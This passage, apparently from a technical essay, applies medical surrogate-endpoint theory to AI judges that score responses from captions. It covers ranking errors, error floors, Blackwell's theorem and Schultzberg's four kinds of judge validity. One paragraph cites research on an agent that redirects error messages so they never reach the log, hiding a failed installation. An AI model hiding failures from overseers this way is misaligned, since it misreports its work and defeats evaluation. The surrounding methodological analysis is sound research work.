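effect on T = effect on S × [P(T=1|S=1) − P(T=1|S=0)].

The treatment effect therefore has the sign that the observed association predicts. The paradox can still arise because Chen and colleagues define it by the effect of *changing* the surrogate, and hidden differences between patients can give that effect the opposite sign from the association.

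The imaginary heart drug badly fails Prentice's fourth condition. Among patients with an irregular heartbeat, 97% survive on placebo and only 10% on the drug, because those on placebo are almost all resilient and those on the drug are mostly vulnerable. Researchers would have to count deaths to notice this, and surrogates are used to avoid having to do so.

Other criteria do exclude the paradox. Wu and colleagues (2011) require that in at least one treatment group, average outcomes improve as the surrogate improves, and that treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones at every level of the surrogate. But checking the second condition again requires outcomes for patients who received the new treatment.

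Yin and colleagues avoid this by using outcomes from an earlier study of the control treatment. For a strong surrogate with two values, let γ be the average effect of the surrogate on the outcome, with 1 as the good result for both. The paradox is impossible if γ exceeds the smaller of

2P(T=1,S=1|Z=0) + P(T=0,S=0|Z=0) and P(S=0|Z=1) + P(T=1,S=1|Z=0).

For the imaginary drug, the second expression is smaller, at 0.070 + 0.302 = 0.372. Because γ is only 0.301, the test correctly does not rule out the paradox. Yin and colleagues also proved that whenever the condition fails, some set of hidden facts could produce both the same data and the paradox, so no analysis of those data could rule it out without further assumptions. The test still requires a strong surrogate and knowledge of γ, a causal effect that an earlier study may have estimated wrongly.

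All of this concerns averages. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) describes a version that affects individuals. A treatment can harm some people even if it worsens nobody's surrogate and improving the surrogate harms nobody. Warfarin shows how this might happen. It prevents strokes in people with a certain heart rhythm disorder, and preventing strokes prolongs life, but it can also cause fatal bleeding.

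| Criterion | Excludes the paradox for averages? | Excludes it for individuals? |
|---|---|---|
| Prentice | No | No |
| Principal surrogate | No | No |
| Strong surrogate | No | Only if the surrogate has two values |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | No |

In one constructed example, Prentice's fourth condition holds exactly and the treatment raises the rate of good outcomes by 3 percentage points, yet it harms 23.5% of patients. A trial can't measure this harm directly because it doesn't show how each patient would have fared on the other treatment.

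### How researchers and regulators choose

Weir and Taylor describe two broad approaches. The first, common in vaccine research, combines the treatment's effect on the surrogate with the surrogate's effect on the outcome, as Prentice's criteria do. The second, common in cancer research, examines how closely treatment effects on the surrogate match treatment effects on the outcome. It includes principal surrogacy and the meta-analysis of many trials.

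Supporters of each approach have good reasons to distrust the others. Roberts and colleagues object that Prentice's criteria establish only correlations. Buyse (2011) worries in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures* that Prentice's strict definition made people too pessimistic about finding any usable surrogate. The causal criteria are closer to what researchers want to know, but they involve quantities nobody can observe. Meta-analysis uses quantities trials can measure, though it needs many trials that measure both endpoints and doesn't explain why the effects match.

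Agencies mostly rely on meta-analysis. Guidance for NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, warns against relying only on an association between patients' surrogate values and their outcomes, especially one from a single trial. *The use of validated and nonvalidated surrogate endpoints*, a study of European drug approvals, likewise ranks trials in which a treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome correspond as the strongest evidence, followed by observational associations and then biological plausibility. Before CAST, only the two weaker kinds of evidence supported suppressing extra heartbeats.

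There is an agreed method for testing a surrogate, but no agreed threshold for passing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classes surrogates as candidates, "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, or validated. A reasonably likely surrogate can support accelerated approval, and a validated one can also support traditional approval. But Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* that the FDA has published no official statistical thresholds for reasonably likely or validated surrogates.

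One research team set rules for validating a surrogate in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The surrogate is whether a sensitive test can still detect cancer cells after treatment, and an FDA advisory committee supported using it for accelerated approval in April 2024. Under the team's rules, a fully validated surrogate needs at least one of two estimates of R²_trial above 0.8, neither below 0.7, and a lower confidence limit above 0.6. It also needs an odds ratio above 3 for the association between patients' test results and their outcomes. Meeting the odds ratio requirement alone is enough for the "reasonably likely" category.

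Ge and colleagues simulated sets of 10 to 30 trials in which they knew the true relationship. When the true R²_trial was 0.30, the rules wrongly accepted the surrogate as fully validated in about 3% to 6% of cases. At 0.65, which is also too low, the rules accepted it in about a quarter of cases. When R²_trial was 0.95 and the individual association was also strong enough, they accepted it in 69% to 75% of cases, so they rejected a good surrogate at least a quarter of the time.

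The surrogate qualified for the easier category, "reasonably likely", in nearly 99% of cases even when R²_trial was 0.30 and there was no individual association, partly because the method greatly overestimated the odds ratio. Ge and colleagues estimated R²_trial at 0.69 (confidence interval 0.28 to 0.89) using data from eleven real myeloma trials. The surrogate would therefore fall short of full validation but qualify as reasonably likely because of its odds ratio of 4.37.

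In *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (2026), Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues try to construct better surrogates by combining several measurements. They note that almost any single measurement that a treatment affects can be scaled so that the treatment's average effect on it equals the average effect on the outcome. Matching one average is therefore weak evidence that a surrogate can be trusted. Their method looks for a combination that matches the treatment's effects on the outcome across different types of patient. In simulations and data from one real experiment, it predicted effects better than established methods. It still assumes that the treatment affects the outcome only through the chosen measurements, given the patient's characteristics.

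### Why a new kind of treatment needs new evidence

Prentice defines a surrogate in relation to both an outcome and a treatment. Buyse and Molenberghs conclude that unless the surrogate and the outcome are effectively the same measurement, the surrogate is a surrogate only for the effects of a particular treatment. The European study's evidence ranking applies the same restriction to regulation, treating a surrogate as validated only for a specific disease and class of interventions.

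Blood pressure shows why the restriction matters. High blood pressure contributes to strokes and heart attacks, and many countries approve drugs because they lower it. Yet Yin and colleagues cite a study of patients with high blood pressure that linked calcium channel blockers, one class of these drugs, with a higher risk of heart attack. The study was observational, so patients' underlying health may explain the link, but their lower blood pressure readings could not show whether the drugs raised the risk.

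A surrogate with a high R²_trial may still fail for a new class of drug. The variance formula for predicting a new trial assumes that the trial's treatment effects follow the same pattern as those in the earlier trials, but the effects of a drug that works differently may not. *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* presents models that let the relationship between the surrogate and the true outcome vary between classes of treatment. They can use evidence from related classes when data are scarce, but how much a new class resembles the old ones is an assumption until someone measures the true outcome for that class.

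Waiting for that measurement removes much of the advantage of having a surrogate. As a compromise, Weir and Taylor recommend that agencies grant more conditional approvals based on the surrogate, then reassess each treatment in a trial that measures the outcome patients care about.

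## When does a description judge put two responses in the right order?

Parts of the medical theory of surrogates also apply to description judges, because predicting which of two responses deserves the higher score is similar to a surrogate's task of predicting how a treatment will change an outcome.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) uses an AI judge's score as a surrogate for expensive outcomes such as expert judgement. It compares whole AI systems and does not discuss descriptions. The mapping below extends the idea by analogy to a pair of responses. Neither the mapping nor the conditions for description judges that follow from it are published results.

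| | Medicine | Description judge |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A patient | A raw input with its question |
| Treatment | Drug or placebo | Response y₁ or response y₂ |
| Surrogate | Heartbeat | Description score, S(c,q,y) |
| Outcome | Survival | True score, R(x,q,y) |

The surrogate is the score, not the caption, because only the score changes with the response. The caption of the cup video exists before anyone answers the question and is the same for both answers, so it can't reflect a difference between them.

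The analogy with medicine is limited because doctors hoped that a steadier heartbeat would keep patients alive, whereas a high description score doesn't make a response correct. The description score and the true score are two measurements of the same response. Landesberg and Narayan likewise treat the judge score as a measurement rather than a cause. Strong surrogacy, which requires the treatment to act only through the surrogate, therefore has no counterpart for a fixed video. The surrogate paradox in its original form has no counterpart either, because it depends on what happens when someone changes the surrogate. Criteria based on what the surrogate predicts, such as Prentice's, still apply.

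When an agent produces the record being described, the link between the outcome and the judge's score is closer to causal. If the agent adds a cup to a basket, the screen changes, the describer describes the screen, and the judge scores the description. The change in the basket also determines the true score. But an action can alter the record without improving the outcome. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give the example of an agent that installs software and can redirect error messages so that they never reach the log. The log then looks better even though the installation still failed.

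A judge is easier to check than a drug in one respect, because people can score both responses to the same video and researchers can observe a ranking reversal directly. A drug trial never shows the same patient's outcome under both treatments. The judge loses this advantage when the outcome is how users behave, because it then scores outputs while the outcome is measured on users, as Schultzberg (2026) notes in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*.

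### The best possible description judge

Many different videos could have produced the cup caption, which omits the colour. An ideal judge would consider all of them, weight each by its probability given the caption and the question, and give a response its average true score:

S*(c,q,y) = E[R(X,q,y) | c,q],

where X is the unknown raw input.

Lang and colleagues use the same kind of formula for a person who sees only part of what an agent did. This evaluator forms a belief about the hidden events and scores the agent by the expected result under that belief. If the log doesn't mention a package, the evaluator must guess whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure, and the score depends on the guess. The ideal judge would use the true probabilities, which no real judge knows exactly.

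Let D(x) = R(x,q,y₁) − R(x,q,y₂) be the true difference in reward between two responses. The ideal judge prefers y₁ when the average of D(X), given the description and the question, is positive. Its ordering is correct for every raw input that fits the description exactly when D(x) has the same sign for all of them. If y₁ is better for some of these inputs and y₂ for others, no description judge can be right every time, because it has to give the same verdict for all of them.

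The cup caption is therefore safe for comparing tea with biscuits, but not red with blue.

The inputs counted as fitting a description must include those that the describer misread. Qwen3-VL-4B wrote "a small gear icon" when the screen showed a loading spinner, so that caption can come from a spinner as well as a gear. In *What Makes for Good Image Captions?*, Chen, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) represent omissions and inventions as a difference between the content of the caption and that of the image, negative for an omission and positive for an invention. With either fault, the same caption can come from inputs for which the two responses should be ranked in opposite orders.

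Only the points on which the responses differ affect their order. If the true score is a sum of marks for separate claims, any claim that both responses make cancels out of D(x). *ClaimDiff-RL* applies this with a judge that sees the image. The judge lists the differences between two captions, such as the colour of an awning or the number of chairs, then checks each one against the image and records whether one caption, both or neither is right. A description judge could make the same list from the responses alone, but it could settle a difference only if the description covers that point, however detailed the rest is.

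Choosing responses by S* gives the highest average true score possible from the caption and the question, but it doesn't always give the fewest wrong orders. Suppose y₁ is better by 1 point in 70% of the videos that fit the caption and worse by 4 points in the rest. The average difference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so S* ranks y₂ higher and gets the order wrong for 70% of those videos. If each response is simply right or wrong, the choice with the highest average score also gives the fewest wrong orders.

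### Scores can be wrong and still give the right order

If the true scores are 5 and 3, description scores of 2.9 and 2.1 are poor estimates but give the right order. To see how much error a comparison can tolerate, write each description score as S = R + ε, where ε is the error. Then

S₁ − S₂ = (R₁ − R₂) + (ε₁ − ε₂).

An error that is the same for both responses cancels when their scores are compared, so a judge can score every response far too low by the same amount without reversing any pair.

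Suppose no score is wrong by more than e, and y₁ is the better response. In the worst case, y₁ scores e too low and y₂ scores e too high, which gives

S₁ − S₂ ≥ (R₁ − R₂) − 2e.

A pair whose true scores differ by more than 2e therefore keeps its order. With errors of up to half a point on a five-point scale, every pair more than one point apart stays in order, but a closer pair may be reversed. For example, true scores of 4.0 and 3.2 could become 3.5 and 3.7.

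In practice, e may be large, because a single missing detail can turn a 5 into a 1. It is often more useful to ask how likely a reversal is. If the errors are normally distributed with the same mean, a standard deviation of s and a correlation of ρ between the two responses, the probability of a reversal is

Φ( −(R₁ − R₂) / (s√(2(1 − ρ))) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 1 and true scores one point apart, this is 24% for unrelated errors and 8% for errors with a correlation of 0.75. Two responses about the same video share a caption, so they may lose marks for the same omission. Two runs by an agent have separate descriptions, so their errors probably cancel less.

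*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows how much a judge's accuracy depends on the gap in quality between two responses. GPT-5 compared pairs of responses in ordinary text conversations, where no image or recording was missing, and its accuracy against reference scores rose from 66.3% for small gaps to 94.1% for large ones. A description judge has the same difficulty with close pairs, and it also lacks whatever the description leaves out.

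### The error floor

Suppose 70% of the videos that fit a caption show a red cup and 30% a blue one, and the judge has to choose between "red" and "blue". Always choosing red is wrong 30% of the time. Choosing red at random 70% of the time is wrong 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), and always choosing blue is wrong 70% of the time. No rule based on the caption and question can have an error rate below 30%, however capable the judge is.

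More generally, let p(c) be the probability that y₁ is the better response, given the caption and the question, and leave out true ties. The lowest possible error rate for that caption is the smaller of p(c) and 1 − p(c). Averaged over all captions, the floor is

E[min(p(C), 1 − p(C))].

If half the captions give the right colour and the other half leave the odds at 70:30, the judge's lowest possible error rate is 15%. Mistaken captions also raise this minimum. If 10% of the cups captioned as red are really blue, the judge still does best to trust those captions, and it will be wrong 10% of the time.

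A description's omissions are sometimes informative. *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind* (2020) reports checking 300 questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs against five human-written captions each. The captions answered at least a third of the questions. They answered 22 of 50 questions where the answer was "yes", but only 13 of 50 where it was "no", probably because people rarely list what isn't in a picture.

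A judge can therefore learn something from what a caption leaves out. Suppose half of a set of videos contain a dog, and the captions mention a dog in 80% of those videos and in none of the others. Among the videos whose captions don't mention a dog, only one in six contains one. A judge that prefers "there is no dog" for those videos is wrong 17% of the time, compared with 50% if it ignored the omission.

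The question can also give away much of the answer. Ahmed and colleagues had five models answer 4,751 questions with and without the image. On MedXpertQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, average accuracy was 41% without the image and 43% with it. On DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, it was 12% without the image and 89% with it. A judge without a caption would probably find the medical answers easier to compare than the document answers. But the models may have failed to use the medical images, so the small gain doesn't prove that the images were unnecessary.

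The 30% floor also assumes that the responses reveal nothing about the video, but they can, because the models under test have seen it. If a good model answers "red" seven times out of eight, the cup is probably red, and a judge that reads all eight answers can use this evidence. If the judge sees only one pair, with one "red" and one "blue" from equally accurate models, the responses don't help it choose and the floor stays at 30%. But a judge that favors the majority answer rewards any mistake that most of the answers share.

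### Sufficiency and Blackwell's theorem

Statisticians call a summary sufficient for an unknown quantity if the full data adds nothing about that quantity once the summary is known. For example, the number of heads in a fixed number of independent coin tosses is sufficient for estimating how often the coin lands heads, because the order of the tosses adds nothing. When a judge compares two responses, the raw input is the data, the description is the summary, and the unknown is which response is better. The raw input determines which is better, so a sufficient description must determine it too. The lowest possible error rate is then zero, although a weak judge can still make mistakes.

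Like sufficiency, Chen and colleagues' measure of caption quality depends on the task. It counts only the information relevant to that task and gives some details more weight than others. They estimate it by having a text model answer questions from captions, as Yang and colleagues did in *CaptionQA*. On 5,000 questions about images, detailed captions from the small model MobileVLM-v2 were less useful than single-sentence captions from InternVL, so a longer caption isn't necessarily closer to sufficient.

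Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, studied when one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision. This is true exactly when the second source is a "garbling" of the first, which means that someone could produce it from the first alone, perhaps with random noise. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, give a short argument for why a garbled source can't be better. Anyone with the original source can produce the garbled version and then follow whatever rule they would have used with it. It is harder to prove the converse, that if one source is not a garbling of another, it is better for at least one decision.

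A description made only from a video is a garbling of it, so in principle a judge that has the video can always do at least as well as one that has only the description. This result assumes that each judge makes the best possible use of its evidence, so Qwen-VL-chat's poor results as a judge of screenshots don't contradict it. It also doesn't cover descriptions that contain outside information, such as the notes in *MTalk-Bench* that probably came from the script.

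Usually no single caption is best for every question. When neither of two captions can be produced from the other, each is better for some questions. For example, "There is a red cup" is enough to answer a question about the cup's colour, while "A woman pours tea" is enough to answer one about the action. But if a summary is written only from a longer caption, the longer caption is at least as good for every comparison.

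Measuring the total amount of information in a description doesn't solve the problem either. Rauh and colleagues construct two signals about an unknown state with three possible values. The first carries about 0.66 bits and the second about 0.31, but the best decisions based on the first have an expected payoff of only 0.375, compared with 0.5 for the second. Much of the first signal's extra information concerns a state in which every choice has a payoff of zero. Similarly, three sentences about the wallpaper in a caption add information but don't help a judge when the question is about the cup.

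Comparing descriptions is simpler when there are only two possible states, such as a red cup and a blue one. Blackwell (1953) showed in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* that the comparison then depends only on the rates of two errors, here choosing "blue" for a red cup and "red" for a blue one. One description is at least as good as another if, for any given rate of one error, it allows an equal or lower rate of the other.

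### What a single agreement figure hides

Suppose a judge is right on 95% of the pairs where the caption covers the point at issue and on 50% of the rest. If captions fail to cover 40% of the pairs, overall accuracy is

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77.

Of the 23 errors in every 100 pairs, 20 occur where the caption leaves out the relevant point. A better text model could raise accuracy only to 80% unless it also guessed better on those pairs. Captions that included every relevant point would raise accuracy to 95% with the same judge.

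The figure of 77% doesn't reveal this, because very different judges can reach it.

| Judge | Share of pairs covered | Accuracy when covered | Accuracy when not covered | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses when the caption is silent | 60% | 95% | 50% | 77% |
| Equally accurate on both | 60% | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Biased when the caption is silent | 80% | 90% | 25% | 77% |

The guessing judge is fairly reliable if developers use it only on questions that the captions cover. Better captions would do little for a judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of pair. The biased judge would improve if it declared a tie whenever the caption doesn't cover the question. Its overall accuracy would rise to 82%, counting a tie as half right.

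The result also depends on the test questions. The LLaVA-Hound check used questions written from the captions, and on a test like that the guessing judge would be right close to 95% of the time. If captions covered only a third of the pairs, roughly the share of blind people's questions that captions could answer, the same judge would be right about 65% of the time. This is only a rough illustration, because a judge can sometimes compare two responses without knowing the full answer.

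*Latent Multimodal Memory Reasoning* (2026) gives a real example of averages hiding such differences, although it tests question-answering systems rather than judges. An AI judge gave a system with multimodal memory an average score of 0.413 for its answers, and the strongest caption-based system 0.402. Yet the multimodal system trailed 0.310 to 0.611 on one type of question, where a dense caption already contained the decisive detail. Its largest advantages were on questions that depended on fine visual details that had to be preserved through an update.

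A correlation can also hide errors in ordering responses to the same prompt. In Landesberg's main test, GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts, and its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, the same figure as in the LLaVA-Hound check. But most of the variation in Landesberg's data was between prompts, because some prompts led to poor responses from every model. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Because so little of the variation was within prompts, the within-prompt correlation contributes about 0.06 to the overall 0.47.

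Choosing between responses depends only on that smaller part. When Landesberg picked the response that GPT-5 scored highest, the improvement over random choice was 21% of what perfect choice would have achieved.

Ties were a large part of the problem, since GPT-5 gave equal scores to about two-thirds of the pairs. In a separate test, Landesberg asked it to compare two responses directly. Among 3,662 pairs with equal scores but different reference scores, it chose a winner 97.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%. Direct comparison works when the judge has the evidence but the scoring is too coarse to reflect it. If a description judge gives equal scores because the caption omits the colour, forcing it to choose only produces a guess or exposes a bias.

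### Prentice's condition for a pair of responses

In this setting, Prentice's fourth condition says that once the description score is known, knowing which response received it reveals nothing more about the true score:

P(R | S, y) = P(R | S).

The condition applies to a collection of inputs, because for a single video each true score is just a fixed number.

The two cup answers can violate this condition. Suppose 70% of the videos with the caption that omits the colour show a red cup and the rest show a blue one, and the true score is 1 for the right colour and 0 for the wrong one. A cautious judge gives both answers 0.5, but "red" is right 70% of the time and "blue" 30%. The condition fails because the answer gives information about the true score that the judge's score doesn't.

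The ideal judge gives "red" 0.7 and "blue" 0.3, and the condition now holds. An answer that scores 0.7 is right 70% of the time, whichever colour it names. But the judge still reverses the order for every video with a blue cup, which is 30% of them. In the medical example from Ma and colleagues, the surrogate also meets the condition, but the treatment still harms some patients. Meeting the condition prevents the scores from systematically favouring one response over another, but the description still omits the cup's colour.

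Landesberg and Narayan use a weaker condition to estimate a system's average quality. After they convert judge scores to the scale of the true outcome, the errors only have to average zero for that system, so errors on individual responses can be large.

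## When does it put models in the right order?

Developers compare models by their average scores, so errors on single responses matter only if they shift the averages. Random errors mostly cancel over many questions, and an error that is the same for both models doesn't affect their order, just as it wouldn't for a pair of responses. But if the judge's average error is larger for one model than for the other, adding questions won't remove the difference.

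A judge has response-level validity if it ranks responses to the same input in the same order as the true score does. It has model-level validity if differences between models' average description scores predict differences between their average true scores. Medicine draws the same distinction between individual-level and trial-level measures.

Studies of ordinary text judges show that the two are only loosely connected. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five AI judges compare 4,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The responses came from nine models, which form 36 model pairs.

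| Judge | Agreement with single votes (kappa) | Model pairs ordered differently from the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 of 36 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the models almost as the voters did, despite a low kappa of 0.30. Part of the disagreement on single pairs comes from the voters, since each pair has only one vote and some votes are odd. Averaging removes much of that noise, but it does not cancel a judge's consistent preference for one provider's models. Compared with the voters, GPT-6 Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's models, and three of the other judges favoured models from their own provider. Even with up to 100 verdicts per model pair, Luna failed to settle on the voters' order for 16 of 23 clearly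 separated pairs.

Agreement between judges doesn't show that their ranking matches a human one. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of how well models follow instructions, three judges agreed only moderately on single items but ranked 14 models almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. These judges could still share a bias. In the Chatbot Arena study, for example, all five judges rated models from Mistral and Alibaba lower than the voters did.

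### Four kinds of validity

Schultzberg, a researcher at Spotify, studies the problem for companies that change AI products. Suppose a team revises the prompt of a customer support agent, and an AI judge scores the new answers higher. The team wants to know whether the new prompt will also resolve more of users' problems, preferably without an A/B test, which gives the old and new versions to randomly chosen users. The paper is about product changes and AI judges in general, not captions, but comparing two models with a description judge raises the same question, with the true score in place of the users' outcome.

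The paper separates four claims that people make when they call a judge valid.

| Level | What it concerns | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Single responses | The judge agrees with people about responses |
| Cross-system | Different models | A benchmark ranks models as people do |
| Unit | Users within one experiment | Score and outcome, both measured on the same users |
| Trial | Changes to a product | Gains in score and gains in outcome for many past changes |

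Deciding on a new change requires trial-level evidence, but most checks of description judges, including the one in the LLaVA-Hound study, are at the output level.

The unit level corresponds to Prentice's condition, under which knowing the treatment doesn't help you predict the outcome once you know the surrogate. Schultzberg uses two constructed examples to prove that this condition can hold without trial-level prediction, and vice versa.

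In one example, every change raises the judge's score by 1 or 2 points and, independently, raises or lowers the outcome by 1 point. If a change raises the score by 2 and lowers the outcome by 1, the outcome in that experiment can still depend on the change entirely through the score, with each extra point of score lowering the outcome by half a point. Prentice's condition can hold like this in every experiment. But the relationship is positive for some changes and negative for others, so a gain in score doesn't help predict whether the next change will improve the outcome.

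In the other example, a change raises the score and the outcome by the same average amount, but each user's two measurements contain separate random noise. The average gain in score predicts the average gain in outcome perfectly. Prentice's condition still fails because the score is only a noisy sign of the change's effect, so if two users have the same score, the one who received the change has the better expected outcome. A judge can therefore predict average gains well even when its individual scores are unreliable.

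A score can predict outcomes well and still put models in the wrong order. Margueritte and colleagues warn that a surrogate chosen for how well it predicts the outcome may rely on measurements that the treatment doesn't affect. Similarly, most of the correlation for GPT-5's scores in Landesberg's test came from differences between prompts.

### Correcting for noise

To measure trial-level validity, a team needs records of many past changes, each with estimates of the gain in score and the gain in outcome. Both estimates are noisy because the judge scored a limited number of responses and the experiment had a limited number of users. The noise makes the relationship between the two gains look weaker than it is.

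In Schultzberg's main example, the true gains in score have a variance of 4 across changes, and noise adds 1. The true gains in outcome have a variance of 0.09, and noise doubles it. If the true squared correlation is 0.6, the observed one is

0.6 × 4/(4 + 1) × 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.24.

The correction subtracts the noise from each variance. A team can estimate the noise from its sample sizes and the spread of its data. The covariance between the two gains needs no correction if their errors are uncorrelated. Here the covariance is about 0.465, so the observed squared correlation is 0.465²/(5 × 0.18) = 0.24, and the corrected one is 0.465²/(4 × 0.09) = 0.6.

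The correction can make the estimate too low or too high. In simulations with 200 past changes and a true value of 0.6, understating the standard errors by 20% gave an average estimate of 0.34. When the errors in score and outcome had a correlation of 0.5, the average estimate was 0.98. The overestimate is more dangerous because it makes a mediocre judge look almost perfect.

The obvious way to test a description judge is to score the same responses twice, once from the description and once from the raw input. This can make the judge seem better at predicting model quality than it is, because if a model happens to produce unusually good responses in the sample, both of its averages rise. Using a separate set of questions for each kind of scoring avoids this.

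The estimate can also be wrong if a team ran experiments only on changes that had already scored well with the judge. The recorded gains in score then cover a narrower range, and the correction may subtract more variance than the records contain. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the resulting estimate is 1 when the true value is 0.6. The same could happen to a developer who asks for human scores only on models that did well with the description judge.

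### When to skip the experiment

Once a team knows how gains in score relate to gains in the outcome, it can decide which changes need an experiment. It first sets the risk it will accept that a released change fails to improve the outcome, say 10%. It then releases changes whose gain in score is above one threshold, drops those below a second, lower threshold, and A/B tests the rest. The upper threshold is the surrogate threshold effect from medicine, applied to a judge's score.

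In the main example, the upper threshold is a gain of 2.94 percentage points and the lower threshold is a loss of 3.02 points. A gain at the upper threshold predicts an improvement in outcome of about 0.28 points, with a standard deviation of 0.22, which leaves a 10% chance of no improvement. About 14% of changes are above the upper threshold and 6% are below the lower one, so about four out of five still need an experiment, even with a squared correlation of 0.6.

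The new score must also be precise. If its standard error rises from 1 point to 2, the upper threshold rises to 5.18, and collecting more records of past changes would not lower it.

These figures assume that the gains follow a normal distribution and that the team knows the true relationship, which in practice it has to estimate. With a target risk of 5%, 20% of simulated teams with 100 past changes got a rule whose risk exceeded the target, compared with 6% of teams with 400.

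### Do not pool unlike changes

The past changes must also be of the same kind as the new one. Schultzberg constructs two groups of changes. Within each group, gains in score and gains in outcome are unrelated, and both have a variance of 1. Both gains average −3 in one group and +3 in the other. Pooling the groups gives a squared correlation of 0.81. The gain in score indicates which group a change belongs to, but it doesn't help choose between two changes from the same group.

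A less extreme simulation imitates small prompt edits and swaps of the underlying model. The squared correlation is 0.72 for the prompt edits, 0.02 for the model swaps, and 0.27 when the two are pooled. When a team applies the pooled rule to model swaps with a target risk of 5%, 10.6% of the swaps it releases fail to improve the outcome.

Schultzberg calls benchmark comparisons between very different models the extreme case of pooling. A much stronger video model is probably better at both what captions mention and what they omit, so a judge that checks only the main objects may rank it correctly. The same judge could be useless for choosing between two fine-tuned versions of one model that differ in how well they read small text.

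High correlations on public benchmarks should be interpreted with care, because models that are far apart in quality are easy to put in the right order. In *MTalk-Bench*, listeners' average scores for the models ranged from about 33 to 77 out of 100. Only large gaps gave a stable order. When two models were close, collecting more comparisons did little to settle which was better.

### Random audits after release

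When a team uses the rule to release changes on the judge's score alone, it doesn't see the outcomes of those changes, so it loses evidence about whether the rule still works. If large gains in score stop helping users, the results of the team's remaining experiments may look much the same as before.

Schultzberg simulates this with a break after which true score gains beyond 2 points reduce the benefit to users. About 19 of every 150 proposed changes are still released without an experiment, and 31% of those fail to improve the outcome, although the rule was supposed to limit this share to 10%. Monitoring the ordinary experiments detected the break in only 1.7% of runs.

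The remedy is to run an experiment on a random share of the changes that the rule would release anyway. With a share of 40%, the team detected the break in 96% of runs, typically within three or four rounds of changes. Smaller shares also work but take longer. The equivalent for a description judge is to pick some of the winning models at random, not because they look suspicious, and rescore them using the raw input.

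### A test on 183 headline experiments

Schultzberg tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. Across 183 experiments, the corrected squared correlation was only 0.023. Noise can't explain the low correlation, because both measurements were fairly precise.

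The rule sensibly sent every change to an experiment, because releasing a headline without one at a 10% risk required a gain of 134 points on a scale with a maximum of 100.

The result is weak evidence about AI judges in general. The judge rated clarity, and a clear headline may attract fewer clicks than one that leaves something out. The data also covered ten kinds of headline change, with only 9 to 27 experiments each, which is too few to tell whether the score works for any particular kind.

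### When the judge is more accurate for one model

Noise shrinks as the sample grows, but bias does not. Schultzberg gives a formula for judges that pass or fail each response. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of good responses that the judge passes, and specificity (Sp) is the share of bad responses that it fails. Let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of good responses from an old and a new model. Then

observed gain = (Se₀ + Sp₀ − 1)(p₁ − p₀) + (Se₁ − Se₀)p₁ − (Sp₁ − Sp₀)(1 − p₁).

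If the judge is equally accurate for both models, the last two terms are zero. The measured gain is then smaller than the true gain but has the same sign, provided that sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, a true gain of 2.0 percentage points appears as 1.7.

Now suppose the new model gives good responses 65% of the time, up from 63%, but the judge's sensitivity is 3 points lower for the new model. The observed gain is

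0.85 × 2.0 − 3 × 0.65 = −0.25 points,

so the better model appears slightly worse. With these numbers, any loss of sensitivity above about 2.6 points reverses the order.

This judge is right about roughly 91% of individual responses. A much worse judge, with a sensitivity and specificity of only 0.60 for both models, would show a gain of 0.4 points and put them in the right order, though it would take about 125,000 responses per model for that gain to be twice its standard error. With the more accurate judge, extra responses only make the wrong order more certain. Schultzberg calculates that with a true gain of 1.6 points and 1,000 tasks per model, a 3-point loss of sensitivity gives the measured gain the wrong sign 58% of the time. With unlimited tasks, the sign would be wrong every time.

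If a team knows only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity each differ by at most 3 points between the models, an observed loss of 0.25 points could reflect any true change from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 3.2. The team therefore can't tell which model is better. Human labels on responses from both models can narrow the range of possible changes by showing how accurate the judge is for each.

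### How a caption can favour one model

A judge that prefers one company's style can be more accurate for some models than for others. Judging from a description adds another cause of unequal accuracy, because models differ in how much they say about details the description omits.

Suppose a strict judge is 30 percentage points less likely to pass a good response that mentions something missing from the caption. If 10% of the old model's good responses do this and 20% of the new model's do, the judge's sensitivity is 3 points lower for the new model. That is enough to produce the reversal above, with the new model ranked lower because its good responses more often give users details that the caption leaves out.

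A lenient judge, by contrast, accepts whatever the caption doesn't contradict. It passes more of the bad responses from a model that invents details the caption doesn't mention, so its specificity is lower for that model. In the same example, a 3-point drop in specificity would add about 1 point to the new model's observed gain.

The order can also reverse when both models describe the same things. Suppose half of each model's claims are about details in the caption and half are about other details in the video.

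| Share of claims that are true | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Captioned details | 90% | 85% |
| Other details | 50% | 80% |
| All claims | 70% | 82.5% |

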